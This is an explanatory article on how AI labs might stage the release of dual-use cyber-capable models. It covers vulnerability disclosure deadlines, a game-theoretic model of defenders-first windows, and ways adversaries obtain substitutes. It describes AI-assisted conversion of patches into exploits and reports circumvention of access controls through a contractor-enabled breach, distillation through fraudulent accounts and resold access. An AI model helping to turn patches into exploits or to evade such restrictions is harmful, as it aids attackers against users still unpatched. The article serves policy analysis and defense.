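# Release policy for dual-use AI models between full release and full withholding

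## What a lab can choose besides releasing or withholding a model

A release policy is an AI lab's set of rules on who gets which version of a model, when, and with what limits. At one extreme, the lab releases the model to everyone at once, either as an online service or as open weights, which are the model's parameters, published so that anyone can download them and the lab can't take them back. At the other extreme, the lab places the model under an embargo and keeps it from everyone outside the company. Labs have many options between these extremes, and those options matter most for dual-use models, whose abilities can be used for both defense and attack.

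Computer security is the main case. The ability to find a weakness in a web browser is equally useful to a defender (anyone who finds and fixes weaknesses, from a large software vendor to a volunteer who maintains a code library) and to an adversary (anyone who would use the model to attack). In April 2026 Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners before any public release, under a programme called Project Glasswing. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) presents two findings about that model together. The UK's AI Security Institute found that it was the first model to complete a simulated multi-step network intrusion from start to finish, and Mozilla used it to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser.

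### How a flaw becomes a patch or an attack

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make software do what its owner never intended. After someone finds one, attackers and defenders have different amounts of work to do.

An adversary and a defender both have to find the flaw first. The adversary then only has to write an exploit (code that takes advantage of the flaw) and use it. The defender has to write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it, and the patch protects only those who do. Testing takes time that the adversary never spends. Landolt and colleagues point out that a defender has to keep the software correct and available as well as secure, and a patch that fixes the flaw but breaks a company's payroll system is little use.

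Adversaries can also find a flaw by studying the patch that fixes it. They compare the patched program with the unpatched one, a technique called diffing, to see what changed and work back to the flaw. A vendor who ships a patch therefore protects users who install it promptly but also helps adversaries attack everyone else.

The final wait often has more than one stage. Willis (2025), writing for Google's security research team Project Zero, distinguishes the "patch gap", between a fix's release and its installation, from an earlier "upstream patch gap". For example, a chip maker may have repaired its driver while the makers of phones with that chip have yet to add the repair to their own updates, so phone owners have nothing to install. Project Zero's tracking page, *Reporting Transparency*, shows how much repair times vary. Among the flaws that vendors had fixed by 3 November 2026, one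 in the font library FreeType took less than a day to repair and one in a graphics product from Imagination took 101 days. The last step, which users depend on for protection, is the hardest to observe from outside. Project Zero lists the date of the first protected user device as unknown for 46 of the 57 fixed flaws on the page.

Defenders have more steps to complete, but some are quick, and a defender who starts early enough will finish first. For about two decades, the security community has tried to give defenders that head start by controlling who knows about a flaw.

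### Coordinated disclosure and its deadline

Under coordinated disclosure, a researcher who finds a vulnerability reports it privately to the vendor and publishes the details only after a set period, usually 90 days. Under Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, if the vendor ships a patch within 90 days, Project Zero publishes 30 days after the patch, so that users have time to install it. A patch on day 83, for example, leads to publication on day 113. If no patch appears by day 90, Project Zero publishes anyway, though a vendor who has nearly finished can ask for 14 more days. When attackers are already exploiting the flaw, the vendor has seven days instead of 90.

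*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) gives the standard argument for publishing a software flaw even when no patch exists. In its model, a coordinator acting in the public interest sets a protected period, during which the flaw stays private, and the vendor decides when to release a patch. If the coordinator publishes immediately, every adversary learns of the flaw while users have no defence. If it never publishes, the vendor has little reason to hurry, and users remain exposed to anyone who finds the flaw independently. The best deadline therefore lies between these extremes, long enough for the vendor to write a patch and short enough to make the vendor write it. The argument does not single out 90 days, which became the norm through industry practice, and the best deadline would shift with how fast vendors patch or how often others rediscover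 a flaw.

Vendors also do not always fix flaws by the deadline. In early November 2026, Project Zero's page for that year listed six flaws that had passed their deadline without a fix, five of them in Google's own Android and Pixel products.

### What cheap discovery does to the deadline

Landolt and colleagues write that coordinated disclosure relies on three conditions: adversaries don't already know the flaw, the vendor patches it before someone else rediscovers it, and most users install the patch before an adversary can reverse-engineer it. AI models that find flaws cheaply make all three conditions harder to meet.

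The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes cases, collected by the security analyst Himanshu Anand, that bear on each condition. In April 2026 Anand reported a critical flaw in an online shop and learned that ten other people had reported the same one within six weeks. Shortly afterwards the researcher Hyunwoo Kim agreed with the distributors of Linux, the open-source operating system, to keep a flaw secret for five days while they prepared patches together. Within hours, other people who had independently found the same class of flaw published it, before any distributor had a patch ready. On the third condition, Anand used a language model to help turn security patches for React, a widely used web framework, into a working exploit. This took 30 minutes, where experienced reverse engineers used to need days.

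These cases come from one practitioner, Anand, who chose them to make a point and has more than ten years in the field, so the half hour doesn't indicate what a novice could do. The duplicate reports are stronger evidence, because if ten honest researchers report the same flaw, others have presumably found it and kept quiet.

Some maintainers have concluded that flaws found with a language model are no longer worth keeping secret. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a discussion on a security mailing list, one participant was tempted to assume that anything a researcher finds with a language model is trivial for others to find too. Coopersmith (2026) replied that the maintainers of the Linux kernel and three widely used DNS servers (the software that turns web names into network addresses) seemed to agree. According to Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Outlines What Qualifies As A Security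 Bug, Responsible AI Use*, the developer Willy Tarreau added a rule to the Linux 7.1 documentation that maintainers should treat AI-assisted reports as public, because several researchers tend to find the same flaw at the same time.

A participant in the kernel developers' thread *Documentation* disagreed, arguing that very few people may know about a bug that anyone could find, and that immediate disclosure reveals it to far more. This objection seems right for a flaw that others merely could rediscover, but much weaker for one that eleven people have already reported. Which situation is more common is an empirical question that anecdotes like Anand's don't settle.

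*Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (Canann, 2019) models a vendor that discloses a flaw by releasing an update. In this model, disclosure can be the best policy only when a hacker can search for unknown flaws with little effort. As Landolt and colleagues read it, this is because such a hacker attacks whether or not the vendor discloses anything. Vendors therefore still have reason to publish fixes when flaws are easy to find, provided that enough users install them. But easier discovery reduces the head start that defenders got from keeping a flaw quiet until its fix was released.

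Practice has split. Project Zero still applied its 90-day deadline to reports that it filed in late October 2026. Anthropic, which uses its models to search open-source software for flaws, has set itself shorter targets: under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* policy, it aims to share details after 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for others, or after a patch. (The security firm VulnCheck quoted a 90-day figure from the same policy, probably from an earlier version.)

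A shorter deadline does little to help a maintainer who already has a backlog, though. Anthropic (2026) reported on its disclosure dashboard that by 2 November it had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, about one in eight. The true share could be higher, because some reports were recent and some maintainers may have patched without telling Anthropic, but flaws were still clearly being found faster than they were being fixed.

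If a flaw cannot stay secret for long, defenders can still get ahead by searching with a better tool than their adversaries have. The decision then moves from the person who holds a bug report to the lab that holds a model. Landolt and colleagues build a three-player game on this idea, in which the lab moves first. The quantity that matters in the game is the capability gap, which is the difference between what defenders and adversaries can do with the models available to each. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, notes that a defenders-first window, when selected defenders have a new model and the public does not, has the same structure as the protected period of Arora and colleagues. The adversary getting a comparable model corresponds to independent rediscovery, and the defenders deploying protection corresponds to the vendor's patch.

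The parallel is imperfect. A patch fixes one flaw, but a model keeps finding new ones for as long as people use it, so there is no natural point at which secrecy is no longer needed. Delay also costs the lab money, which gives it a financial incentive to choose a shorter window than the public would want.

### Earlier ideas about partial release

Labs used time in this way before cyber capability made the issue urgent. OpenAI announced its text-generating model GPT-2 on 14 February 2019, citing the risk that people would use it to produce deceptive or abusive text at scale. It released a small version immediately and larger ones in stages, ending with the weights of the largest on 5 November, 264 days after the announcement. Commey calls this staged release the canonical example of time as a policy instrument. It was a blunt instrument because everyone except some research partners waited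 equally long, whatever they meant to do with the model.

Toby Shevlane and Irene Solaiman both treat release as a matter of degree. Shevlane's work on structured access (2022) shifted attention from when people get a model to how they use it. The developer keeps the model on its own servers and mediates every use, so it can watch for misuse and cut a user off. Solaiman's gradient of release (2023) runs from staged access through hosted services and downloadable weights to fully open systems.

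OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework each define levels of dangerous capability at which the lab must add safeguards before deployment or withhold the model. Landolt and colleagues call this a binary question of whether to deploy at all. That is slightly unfair, since by their own account a threshold can also trigger extra safeguards, and a deployment with safeguards already falls between full release and full withholding. They are more convincing when they point out that a lab whose framework permits release still has to decide who gets the model first and how long everyone else should wait, which the thresholds don't cover.

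### The levers

Whom a limit affects depends on who has a substitute, meaning another model or route that gives them a comparable capability. Commey distinguishes sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminal groups, from opportunistic ones. Sophisticated adversaries can steal weights, buy access through intermediaries or turn to a foreign model, while opportunistic ones mostly use whatever is cheap and openly available. Many defenders are closer to the opportunistic group in this respect. A volunteer maintainer, for example, can't steal a model and usually can't afford an expensive one.

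| Lever | What the lab decides | Whom it affects most | Can the lab reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | How long a defenders-first window lasts before public release | Adversaries without a substitute, and defenders outside the selected group, who wait just as long | The lab can extend the window while it is open. After public release it can withdraw a hosted model, but not downloaded weights |
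| Recipients | Who gets the model or its less restricted version, including trusted access (looser limits for users whose identity and purpose the lab has checked) | Defenders who are too small or too little known to qualify, and adversaries who must now steal or borrow access | Yes for future use of a hosted model. The lab cannot take back what a recipient has already found or leaked |
| Guardrails | Which requests the model refuses, the lab blocks, or the lab reroutes to an older or weaker model (fallback) | Opportunistic adversaries, and legitimate users whose work resembles an attack. Sophisticated adversaries may find a way round | Yes on a hosted model. Users of open weights can strip guardrails out, and the lab cannot put them back |
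| Throttling | How much, how fast or how well the model works for some users or tasks | Heavy users on both sides, such as anyone who scans a large body of code | Yes on a hosted model |
| Price | What access costs | Volunteers, small organisations and opportunistic adversaries. Well-funded adversaries hardly notice | Yes on a hosted model. The lab cannot charge again for weights that people already hold |
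| Form of release | Hosted service or open weights | Everyone. Hosting lets the lab monitor and cut off users, and shows it their prompts. Open weights let users inspect, adapt and run the model privately | In one direction only: a lab can open a hosted model later, but cannot recall open weights |

The choice in the last row, whether to host the model or publish its weights, affects most of the others. While the model stays on the lab's servers, the lab can loosen or tighten every other choice as evidence comes in. Once the weights are public, it can adjust almost none of them. Guardrails on open weights may still deter casual misuse, as Commey argues, but only because some people won't bother to remove them. A lab that is unsure of its judgement therefore has a reason to start with hosting, though this is not a reason to host the model permanently. Hosting also has drawbacks, such as concentrating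 access and exposing defenders' confidential work to the provider.

Revoking a user's access also doesn't disable any exploit the user has already developed, which still works until somebody patches the flaw and the patch reaches the machines at risk.

Most of the levers restrict defenders as well as attackers. Friction is the legitimate work that guardrails or throttling block or slow, and a lab has to count it as a loss to defence. Choosing recipients also weakens defence, because every defender the lab leaves out keeps working with older tools. When Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected firms, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos* that some security experts and open-source developers believed the world would be safer if every defender could use it. Whether they are right depends on two quantities that are not in the table: how much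 protection the chosen defenders can put in place before the others catch up, and how soon adversaries would have had something comparable anyway.

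## Calculating what a head start for defenders is worth

Landolt and colleagues used their three-player game to calculate how long a defenders-first window should last, in an October 2026 paper for GameSec, a conference on game theory and AI for security. They applied the game to the step from Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released publicly in February 2026, to Mythos Preview, and calculated that the best window was 24 weeks.

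A lab should not copy that number, because several of the inputs are guesses. The calculation is still worth following because it shows which facts determine the right length for the head start and which of those nobody has measured.

### The lab chooses first

Landolt and colleagues describe a release as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a choice and the others respond. The lab commits to a window W, the number of rounds during which the defender has the new model and the adversary does not. If W is zero, everyone gets the model at the same time. If W is 12, the defender gets it immediately and the adversary gets it 12 rounds later, when it becomes public. The lab can also choose an embargo, in which case both sides use the previous model until the game ends.

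The defender and the adversary then race over a few flaws in the same software. Each player takes one action per round, on one flaw. The adversary has to find the flaw and write an exploit, and can then attack in every remaining round. The defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. Shipping always works, but every other step in the race succeeds with some fixed probability. A player who fails can try again in the next round.

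These probabilities depend on which AI model the player has. Each AI model has five rates: the chance per round of finding a flaw, writing an exploit, turning a shipped patch into an exploit, writing a patch, and testing a patch. The window affects the race only by determining when the adversary moves from the old model's rates to the new model's.

The rate for turning patches into exploits applies once the defender ships a patch, because the adversary can then find the flaw by diffing instead of independently. The share of machines with the patch, which Landolt and colleagues call coverage, grows by 0.11 per round until all machines have it after nine rounds. An attack does one unit of damage per round if no machine has the patch, and 0.6 units if 40% do.

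The race is zero-sum, so the adversary gains exactly what the defender loses and cares only about damage. Real attackers have costs and would attack less, so Landolt and colleagues treat the harm from this adversary as an upper bound.

The analysis uses backward induction, solving the last round first, to find how the race goes when both players choose well. Every position is worth zero once the game is over, because nothing more can happen. For each possible position in the last round (how far each side has got with each flaw, and when the defender shipped any patch), the analysis finds the defender's best choice against the adversary's best reply, which gives the position's value. It uses those values to solve the round before, and continues back to the start. The number of positions grows so fast with the number of flaws that the analysis covers at most three flaws.

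The lab can now compare its options with one formula:

Lab's payoff = defender welfare − (delay cost per round × rounds withheld)

Defender welfare is the negative of the expected damage, minus a small cost for running the AI model each time the defender acts. The number of rounds withheld is zero for public release, W for a window and the whole game for an embargo. The lab calculates the payoff for every possible W and for an embargo, then picks the option with the highest payoff. The formula is generous to the lab because it counts all the damage to defenders as if it were the lab's own loss.

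### Where the inputs come from

Landolt and colleagues chose a game of 48 rounds, each lasting seven days. They based the speed of patching on the *Vulnerability Statistics Report 2025* (2025) from the security-testing firm Edgescan, which says software companies take an average of 63 days to fix a flaw after its first detection. That is nine rounds, so the coverage rate is one ninth, or 0.11. They had no public data on what delay costs a lab, so they tried values from 0 to 0.5 per round and used 0.05 for the main results.

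Nobody can look up the chance that an attacker with Mythos Preview writes a working exploit in a given week. The five rates were therefore estimated with a method from *Scalable Delphi* by Lorenz and Fritz (2026), who also co-wrote the paper on the release game. In an ordinary Delphi study, experts make estimates separately, read an anonymous summary of each other's reasons and revise their estimates. Lorenz and Fritz replace the experts with a language model playing different roles. Here GPT-5.1 played five security specialists, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer. Each was given benchmark results for attack and defence, data on how quickly patches become exploits, and the developers' own documentation of each AI model.

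The table gives the panel's mean for each rate, with the standard deviation across the five roles.

| AI model | Find a flaw | Write an exploit | Turn a patch into an exploit | Write a patch | Test a patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.07 ± 0.03 | 0.04 ± 0.02 | 0.06 ± 0.03 | 0.09 ± 0.05 | 0.12 ± 0.06 |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 0.12 ± 0.03 | 0.07 ± 0.03 | 0.10 ± 0.03 | 0.15 ± 0.05 | 0.20 ± 0.06 |
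| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.17 ± 0.04 | 0.12 ± 0.03 | 0.15 ± 0.03 | 0.22 ± 0.06 | 0.28 ± 0.06 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.22 ± 0.04 | 0.14 ± 0.04 | 0.17 ± 0.02 | 0.24 ± 0.06 | 0.29 ± 0.06 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 0.31 ± 0.06 | 0.26 ± 0.08 | 0.29 ± 0.06 | 0.31 ± 0.06 | 0.37 ± 0.07 |

Each defensive step is more likely to succeed than writing an exploit, but the defender has more steps to get through. The last two rows matter most for Anthropic's decision. From Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the success rate for writing an exploit nearly doubles, while the rates for writing and testing a patch each rise by less than a third.

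### A worked example

A simpler version of the race, in which the software has only one flaw, shows where the benefit of a window comes from. The calculations use the rates in the table, but they are this reference's own and not results from Landolt and colleagues. If a step succeeds with probability p in each round, it takes 1/p rounds on average. Each side's average wait is the sum of the averages for its steps, plus one round for the defender to ship the patch.

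| Policy | Adversary's average wait for an exploit | Defender's average wait to ship a patch | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public release | 1/0.31 + 1/0.26 = 7.1 rounds | 1/0.31 + 1/0.31 + 1/0.37 + 1 = 10.2 rounds | Adversary, by 3.1 rounds |
| Defenders-first window | 1/0.22 + 1/0.14 = 11.7 rounds | 1/0.31 + 1/0.31 + 1/0.37 + 1 = 10.2 rounds | Defender, by 1.5 rounds |
| Embargo | 1/0.22 + 1/0.14 = 11.7 rounds | 1/0.22 + 1/0.24 + 1/0.29 + 1 = 13.2 rounds | Adversary, by 1.5 rounds |

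The window row assumes that the window lasts until the race is over. Under public release, the adversary is about three weeks ahead. The window slows the adversary without slowing the defender, which puts the defender about 11 days ahead. An embargo slows both, but it still leaves the adversary in a weaker position than public release does, because Mythos Preview speeds up exploit writing more than it speeds up any of the defender's tasks.

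Luck also affects each race, which averages don't show. If every step is an independent weekly trial at these rates, the defender ships a patch before the adversary has an exploit about 25% of the time under public release, 38% under an embargo and 49% with a window. The window therefore roughly doubles the defender's chances compared with public release, but only to about even.

The example leaves out attacks that an adversary derives from a shipped patch. It also ends when the defender ships a patch, although users still have to install it. With a window, only about 17% of machines would have the patch installed by the time the average adversary is ready. Neither side makes choices in the example, whereas in the full game the players decide which flaw to work on and the defender can choose when to release a patch.

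### What happens when both sides share each new model

Landolt and colleagues first solved the full game for public release, giving both sides the same AI model each time. Attack frequency, roughly the share of rounds in which the adversary attacks, rises from 0.27 with GPT-4o to 0.34 with Mythos Preview. Defender welfare barely changes, going from −13.79 to −13.22. The adversary attacks more often, but patches arrive sooner and the average attack does less damage. They call this a Red Queen's race, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place. They conclude that defenders benefit from having a better model than the adversary, but gain very little when both sides have the better model.

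They attribute this to the defender's longer series of steps, but that can't be the whole explanation. If a new model doubled every rate for both sides, an adversary who was three weeks ahead in the worked example would be only two weeks ahead. The defender is hurt more because exploit writing improved fastest. Its rate rises more than sixfold from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, while the rates for writing and testing patches rise a little over threefold. In the worked example, a defender with GPT-4o was ahead of an adversary with GPT-4o (34.7 rounds against 39.3), and defenders lost that lead only with Opus 4.5. A future model that was mainly better at testing patches might help defenders even if everyone got it on the same day. Results from the game support this, because when Landolt and colleagues varied each rate, the rates for testing and writing patches had the most effect on defender welfare.

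The length of the game also makes the older models look better than they should. At GPT-4o's rates, the average adversary needs 39 of the 48 rounds to get an exploit, so much of the damage would come after the game ends and isn't counted. With Mythos Preview, most of the damage falls within the 48 rounds. Over a longer game, sharing better models might look like progress for defenders. This problem hardly affects the comparison between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, where both sides finish well before the end.

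*Certifying Ghosts* (2026) provides some direct evidence from 23 contests between AI agents with similar abilities. Defending agents patched 54.3% of vulnerabilities, while attacking agents gained initial access in 28.3% of cases. The difference was no longer statistically significant once the defenders also had to keep services running and prevent every intrusion. This looks more like a draw than a win for attackers. But the two percentages measure different things, and the contests had no users who took weeks to install a patch, a delay that causes much of the damage in the game.

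### The best window

When there are two flaws, the best window for the release of Mythos Preview is 24 rounds, or about 168 days. Compared with public release, this window raises defender welfare by 3.48 units, about a quarter of the total loss, and lowers attack frequency from 0.34 to 0.27.

The benefit of waiting levels off. If the adversary stayed on Opus 4.6 while the defender had Mythos Preview, defender welfare would be 3.75 units higher than under public release, and a 24-round window already achieves nearly all of that gain. At 0.05 units per round, the lab loses 1.2 units over that window. Another 24 rounds would lose it another 1.2 and add at most about 0.3 to defender welfare. The worked example suggests this is because, even with Opus 4.6, an adversary working on a single flaw would have an exploit by round 24 in about 93% of cases.

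The best window is about half as long with one flaw as with two, probably because each player can work on only one flaw per round. A defender with two flaws therefore needs the better model for longer.

Landolt and colleagues then tested how much the answer depends on the panel's estimates. For each step from one AI model to the next, they used the panel's means and standard deviations to draw 150 random sets of rates, and solved the one-flaw game for each set.

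| Release | Draws in which a window is best | Median window, in rounds (10th to 90th percentile) | Average gain in defender welfare over public release | Average reduction in attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to o4-mini | 87% | 25 (8 to 36) | 4.06 | 41% |
| o4-mini to Opus 4.5 | 85% | 19 (9 to 25) | 2.94 | 32% |
| Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | 80% | 11 (2 to 15) | 1.31 | 14% |
| Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview | 95% | 12 (9 to 15) | 2.17 | 23% |

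A window comes out best in 80 to 95% of draws. The share is lowest for Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, because the two models have very similar rates and holding the newer one back gains little. This suggests that a lab should base each window on how much the new model improves on what the public already has, rather than give every release the same one.

The 95% covers only the disagreement between five roles played by one language model, so it is not the probability that a window was the right decision for Mythos Preview.

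### How far to trust the estimated rates

To test their method, Lorenz and Fritz hid one AI agent's score on a security benchmark and asked the panel to predict it from the other agents' scores. With GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1 in the panel's roles, the predictions were off by about 5 percentage points on average. They also repeated a study in which two panels of human experts estimated how much AI would help people write malware. GPT-5.1's answers differed from those of one human panel by 5 points on average, while the two human panels differed from each other by 16.6.

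These are good results for the tasks they cover, but the release game requires converting benchmark scores into the chance of success in a week of work on real software. Lorenz and Fritz acknowledge that no one has observed the true values, so the conversion can't be checked against them.

The panel probably also understates its own uncertainty. Lorenz and Fritz found that when one language model played different roles, its answers initially differed by 2.4 points, and by only 0.5 points after discussion. When different language models played the same role, their answers still differed by 4.4 points after discussion. Landolt and colleagues used GPT-5.1 for all five roles so that none of the five assessed models would judge itself, but this also removed the larger source of disagreement. If GPT-5.1 rates every offensive step too low, sampling each rate independently around its estimates won't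 reveal the error.

One of the rates, a 0.29 chance per week of turning a patch into an exploit with Mythos Preview, looks too low. It implies an average wait of about 24 days, but Himanshu Anand did it in half an hour with a language model's help, and Landolt and colleagues write that the time has fallen to hours. This may not matter much, because their results are least sensitive to this rate. The worked example shows one reason: the defender's average lead is already so short that faster copying can't shorten it much. With a window, the defender ships at round 10.2 on average, so an adversary who could copy any patch within a week would be ready at 11.2 instead of 11.7.

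### The cost of delay and the speed of patching

The result depends heavily on the delay cost. At 0.05 per round, the lab treats 20 weeks of delay as no worse than one week of attacks on a single unpatched flaw. A lab that is losing customers to a rival may consider delay worse than that. If the delay cost were above about 0.15 per round, a 24-round window would be worse for the lab than public release, although a shorter window could still be better.

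Landolt and colleagues also chose a delay cost of 0.05 from within the range where the best window is neither zero nor the whole game, so getting an intermediate answer is partly a result of that choice. They acknowledge that the exact length depends on the cost they picked. Their stronger finding is that some window beat public release at every delay cost they examined for Mythos Preview.

The coverage rate rests on a doubtful reading of Edgescan's 63 days, which is an average but which the game treats as the time by which every machine has the patch. If coverage grows steadily and is complete after nine weeks, the average machine gets the patch after four and a half weeks. For the average to be nine weeks, full coverage would have to take 18 weeks, at a rate of about 0.06 per round. Even that would be optimistic for many organisations. Construction companies took 104 days on average, and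 at companies with more than 1,000 employees, 45.4% of the flaws found over a year were still open. In Edgescan's *2026 Vulnerability Statistics Report* (2026), the average had fallen to 53 days for software companies and risen to 123 for construction companies, while large companies left 37% of flaws open.

Slower patching increases the damage after every patch, whichever policy the lab chooses. It also makes patches more useful to adversaries, because more machines remain exposed while they derive exploits from them. In the game, exploits derived from patches account for up to 54% of the adversary's exploits when patch coverage grows slowly and there are two flaws, but almost none once coverage grows faster than about 0.45 per round. The right head start for the same AI model may therefore depend on whether its users mostly defend browsers that update themselves or factory equipment that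 operators are reluctant to shut down.

### What happened after an actual window opened

Project Glasswing allows a first comparison of the game with real events. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared 13 firms in the programme with 267 Chinese firms, from six months before the launch to six months after it. Anthropic bars the Chinese firms from all its models.

The firms with access increased the number of flaws they disclosed by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms. Some of that gap may have causes other than access, because Anthropic chose the participants, and Chinese firms are smaller and disclose flaws under different rules. Relative to 26 large firms outside China, the increase was about 40% and statistically weaker. Mosk could use that comparison only until May 2026, because some of those firms may have joined the programme afterwards. In both comparisons,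 defenders with the better model seem to have found more flaws, as the game assumes.

The game also implies that Mythos Preview should shorten the time from finding a flaw to shipping a patch by about a fifth, from 8.6 rounds to 6.9. Mosk measured something close to this for flaws that researchers reported to vendors through the Zero Day Initiative. The time to a fix fell by about 28% at the firms with access, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change.

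Real fixes take much longer than those in the game. Before the launch, these firms typically took about 109 days to fix a reported flaw, compared with 60 at the game's rates for Opus 4.6. If Mythos Preview cut the 109 days by a fifth, a defender in the worked example would need about 16 rounds to find and fix a flaw, while an adversary with Opus 4.6 would still need 11.7. The window would then shorten the adversary's lead without reversing it. But the game's adversary is also too fast. Commey points out that a real attacker has to choose targets, get in, stay in and avoid being caught, and that benchmarks measure only the first part of this work.

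The evidence doesn't settle the most important question, whether attackers did less damage. At the firms with access, attackers exploited about 6.5 flaws a month within three months of disclosure, both before and after the launch. The game predicts roughly a fifth fewer attacks. Mosk's numbers rule out a doubling but not a moderate change in either direction, so a fall of that size could easily go unnoticed. He also notes that the exploits used in the first months after the launch were largely developed before it, so any benefit would take longer to appear. He could see when vendors fixed flaws but not when users installed the fixes.

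The game also differs from reality in having at most three flaws, and going from one to two doubles the best window. Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws within a month and had yet to disclose most of them, while Mosk's estimate implies about 470 extra disclosures a month. Real defenders can work on many flaws in parallel, so it would be wrong to keep doubling the window as the number of flaws grows. But such a large backlog makes it more likely that people's capacity to test and ship patches, rather than the AI model's ability to find flaws, determines how long defenders need.

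### One defender, one release and no leaks

In the game, the defender always knows how far the adversary has progressed on each flaw, whereas real defenders usually find out only when an attack begins. Landolt and colleagues accept that this makes the defender too strong, but argue that a window would still do better than the other policies, because its benefit comes from the difference between the AI models and not from what the defender knows. This is plausible, since the defender has the same advantage under every policy, but they did not check it by solving a version in which the adversary's progress is hidden.

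They also assume that the defender starts using the new model at full strength on the first day. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), defenders in critical sectors find AI tools hard to adopt because there are no standard ways to check their quality, while attackers have no such constraint. The defender's lead in the worked example is 11 days, so an organisation that takes two weeks to approve the new tool loses the whole lead before it starts work. Commey lists the time between access to a model and working protection among the quantities that nobody has measured, and it may be the most useful one to measure for anyone setting a window.

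The game covers a single release and gives the adversary only one older model to use. A real 24-week window is long enough for newer models to come out. Project Glasswing began on 7 April 2026, and by the end of May Anthropic had released both Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 to the public, so the models available to adversaries improved while the window was open. Windows for successive models can also overlap.

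Landolt and colleagues list several extensions they did not model: differences among defenders, guardrails, throttling, repeated releases and competition between labs. They compare a window only with public release and with an embargo, so their result doesn't show that a window is better than, say, releasing the model to everyone with strong guardrails.

Finally, they assume that no adversary steals the new model, borrows someone's access or finds a substitute elsewhere during the window. In the worked example, the whole benefit comes from making the adversary wait 11.7 rounds instead of 7.1. An adversary who gets Mythos Preview on the first day waits only 7.1 rounds, while a defender whom the lab did not select still has Opus 4.6 and needs 13.2, so that defender is worse off than under public release.

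## Estimating whom restricted access delays

The release game assumes that adversaries have no comparable model until the window ends. Commey's model, first published in July 2026, drops that assumption. Restricting an AI model delays only people who can't get a similar capability elsewhere, so a lab has to estimate how long each group would take to find a substitute.

Commey's model includes sophisticated adversaries, opportunistic adversaries and distributed defenders, the many maintainers and organisations that protect their own systems, often on small budgets. Cheap access increases the number of opportunistic adversaries. But if sophisticated adversaries find substitutes faster than distributed defenders do, restricting access can delay the defenders more than the adversaries it was meant to stop.

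### Routes to a substitute

An actor without access has six main ways to get the capability: stealing the weights, obtaining leaked weights, distillation (training a model on another model's outputs), buying resold access, developing its own model, and using a model that another lab releases.

An adversary who stole the model could run it without the lab's monitoring. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of such theft as of December 2025, but warned that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. A thief would have good reason to keep the theft secret, so the lack of public cases is weak evidence that theft is rare.

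Leaks have already happened. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, citing Bloomberg, reports that a small group from a private online channel gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, with help from a member who worked as a contractor for the company. They reportedly used it for harmless tasks such as building simple websites. A hostile group with the same access would have had the model from the first day of the window.

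Distillation happens on a much larger scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses the Chinese labs DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling the company's Claude models through more than 16 million exchanges, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a US government advisory, names six Chinese companies and states that Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on data from Claude Fable 5. Moonshot has denied creating K3 this way. Some of the advisory's details also look careless. It dates one DeepSeek campaign to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but lists Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in September 2025, among the models DeepSeek copied from.

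A distilled model is usually a partial substitute for the original. According to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, distillation can preserve selected skills but can't reproduce a leading model's full capabilities. Those skills may still be enough for an attacker. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* warns that a second model could learn cyber skills without the original's safeguards.

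Resold access lets the buyer use the original model. Chinese companies use a grey market of intermediaries to get around US labs' regional restrictions, according to the NSA, CISA and FBI. *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* (Tom's Hardware) cites an Anthropic report that Moonshot used 5,380 fraudulent accounts to pass almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Anthropic in ten days.

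Distillation and large-scale resale both require querying the model many times, so serving it only to a few dozen vetted partners should prevent most of both until the window ends. Restricting access does much less about an adversary who develops a model or waits for another lab to publish one. Even when a lab publishes a model's weights, some people can't run them. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026, but recommends at least 64 specialised processors to run it, which a state agency can afford but a volunteer maintainer almost certainly can't.

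Whether a substitute is good enough depends on the task. The R Street Institute, a free-market US think tank, argues against selective access partly because attackers already have capable open models. It cites a test by Aisle, a company that sells vulnerability repair, in which all eight open models it tried detected a FreeBSD flaw that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. But Aisle gave the models the relevant code, and much of the work in a real search is finding that code inside an entire operating system. The test therefore shows that cheap models can help check suspicious code, but not that they can replace Mythos Preview in a full attack.

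Commey gives each group one overall rate, the sum of the rates for its separate routes. If an adversary's total rate is 0.95 per year, its average wait is 1.05 years. Closing a route that contributes 0.5 would increase the wait to 2.2 years, but closing one that contributes 0.05 would add only about three weeks. The sum is correct only if the routes are independent, and they may not be. International Business Times UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* reports anonymous claims that Chinese labs turned to OpenAI after Anthropic tightened its defences. Nobody has published evidence for those claims, but if they are true, closing one route would gain less time than the sum implies.

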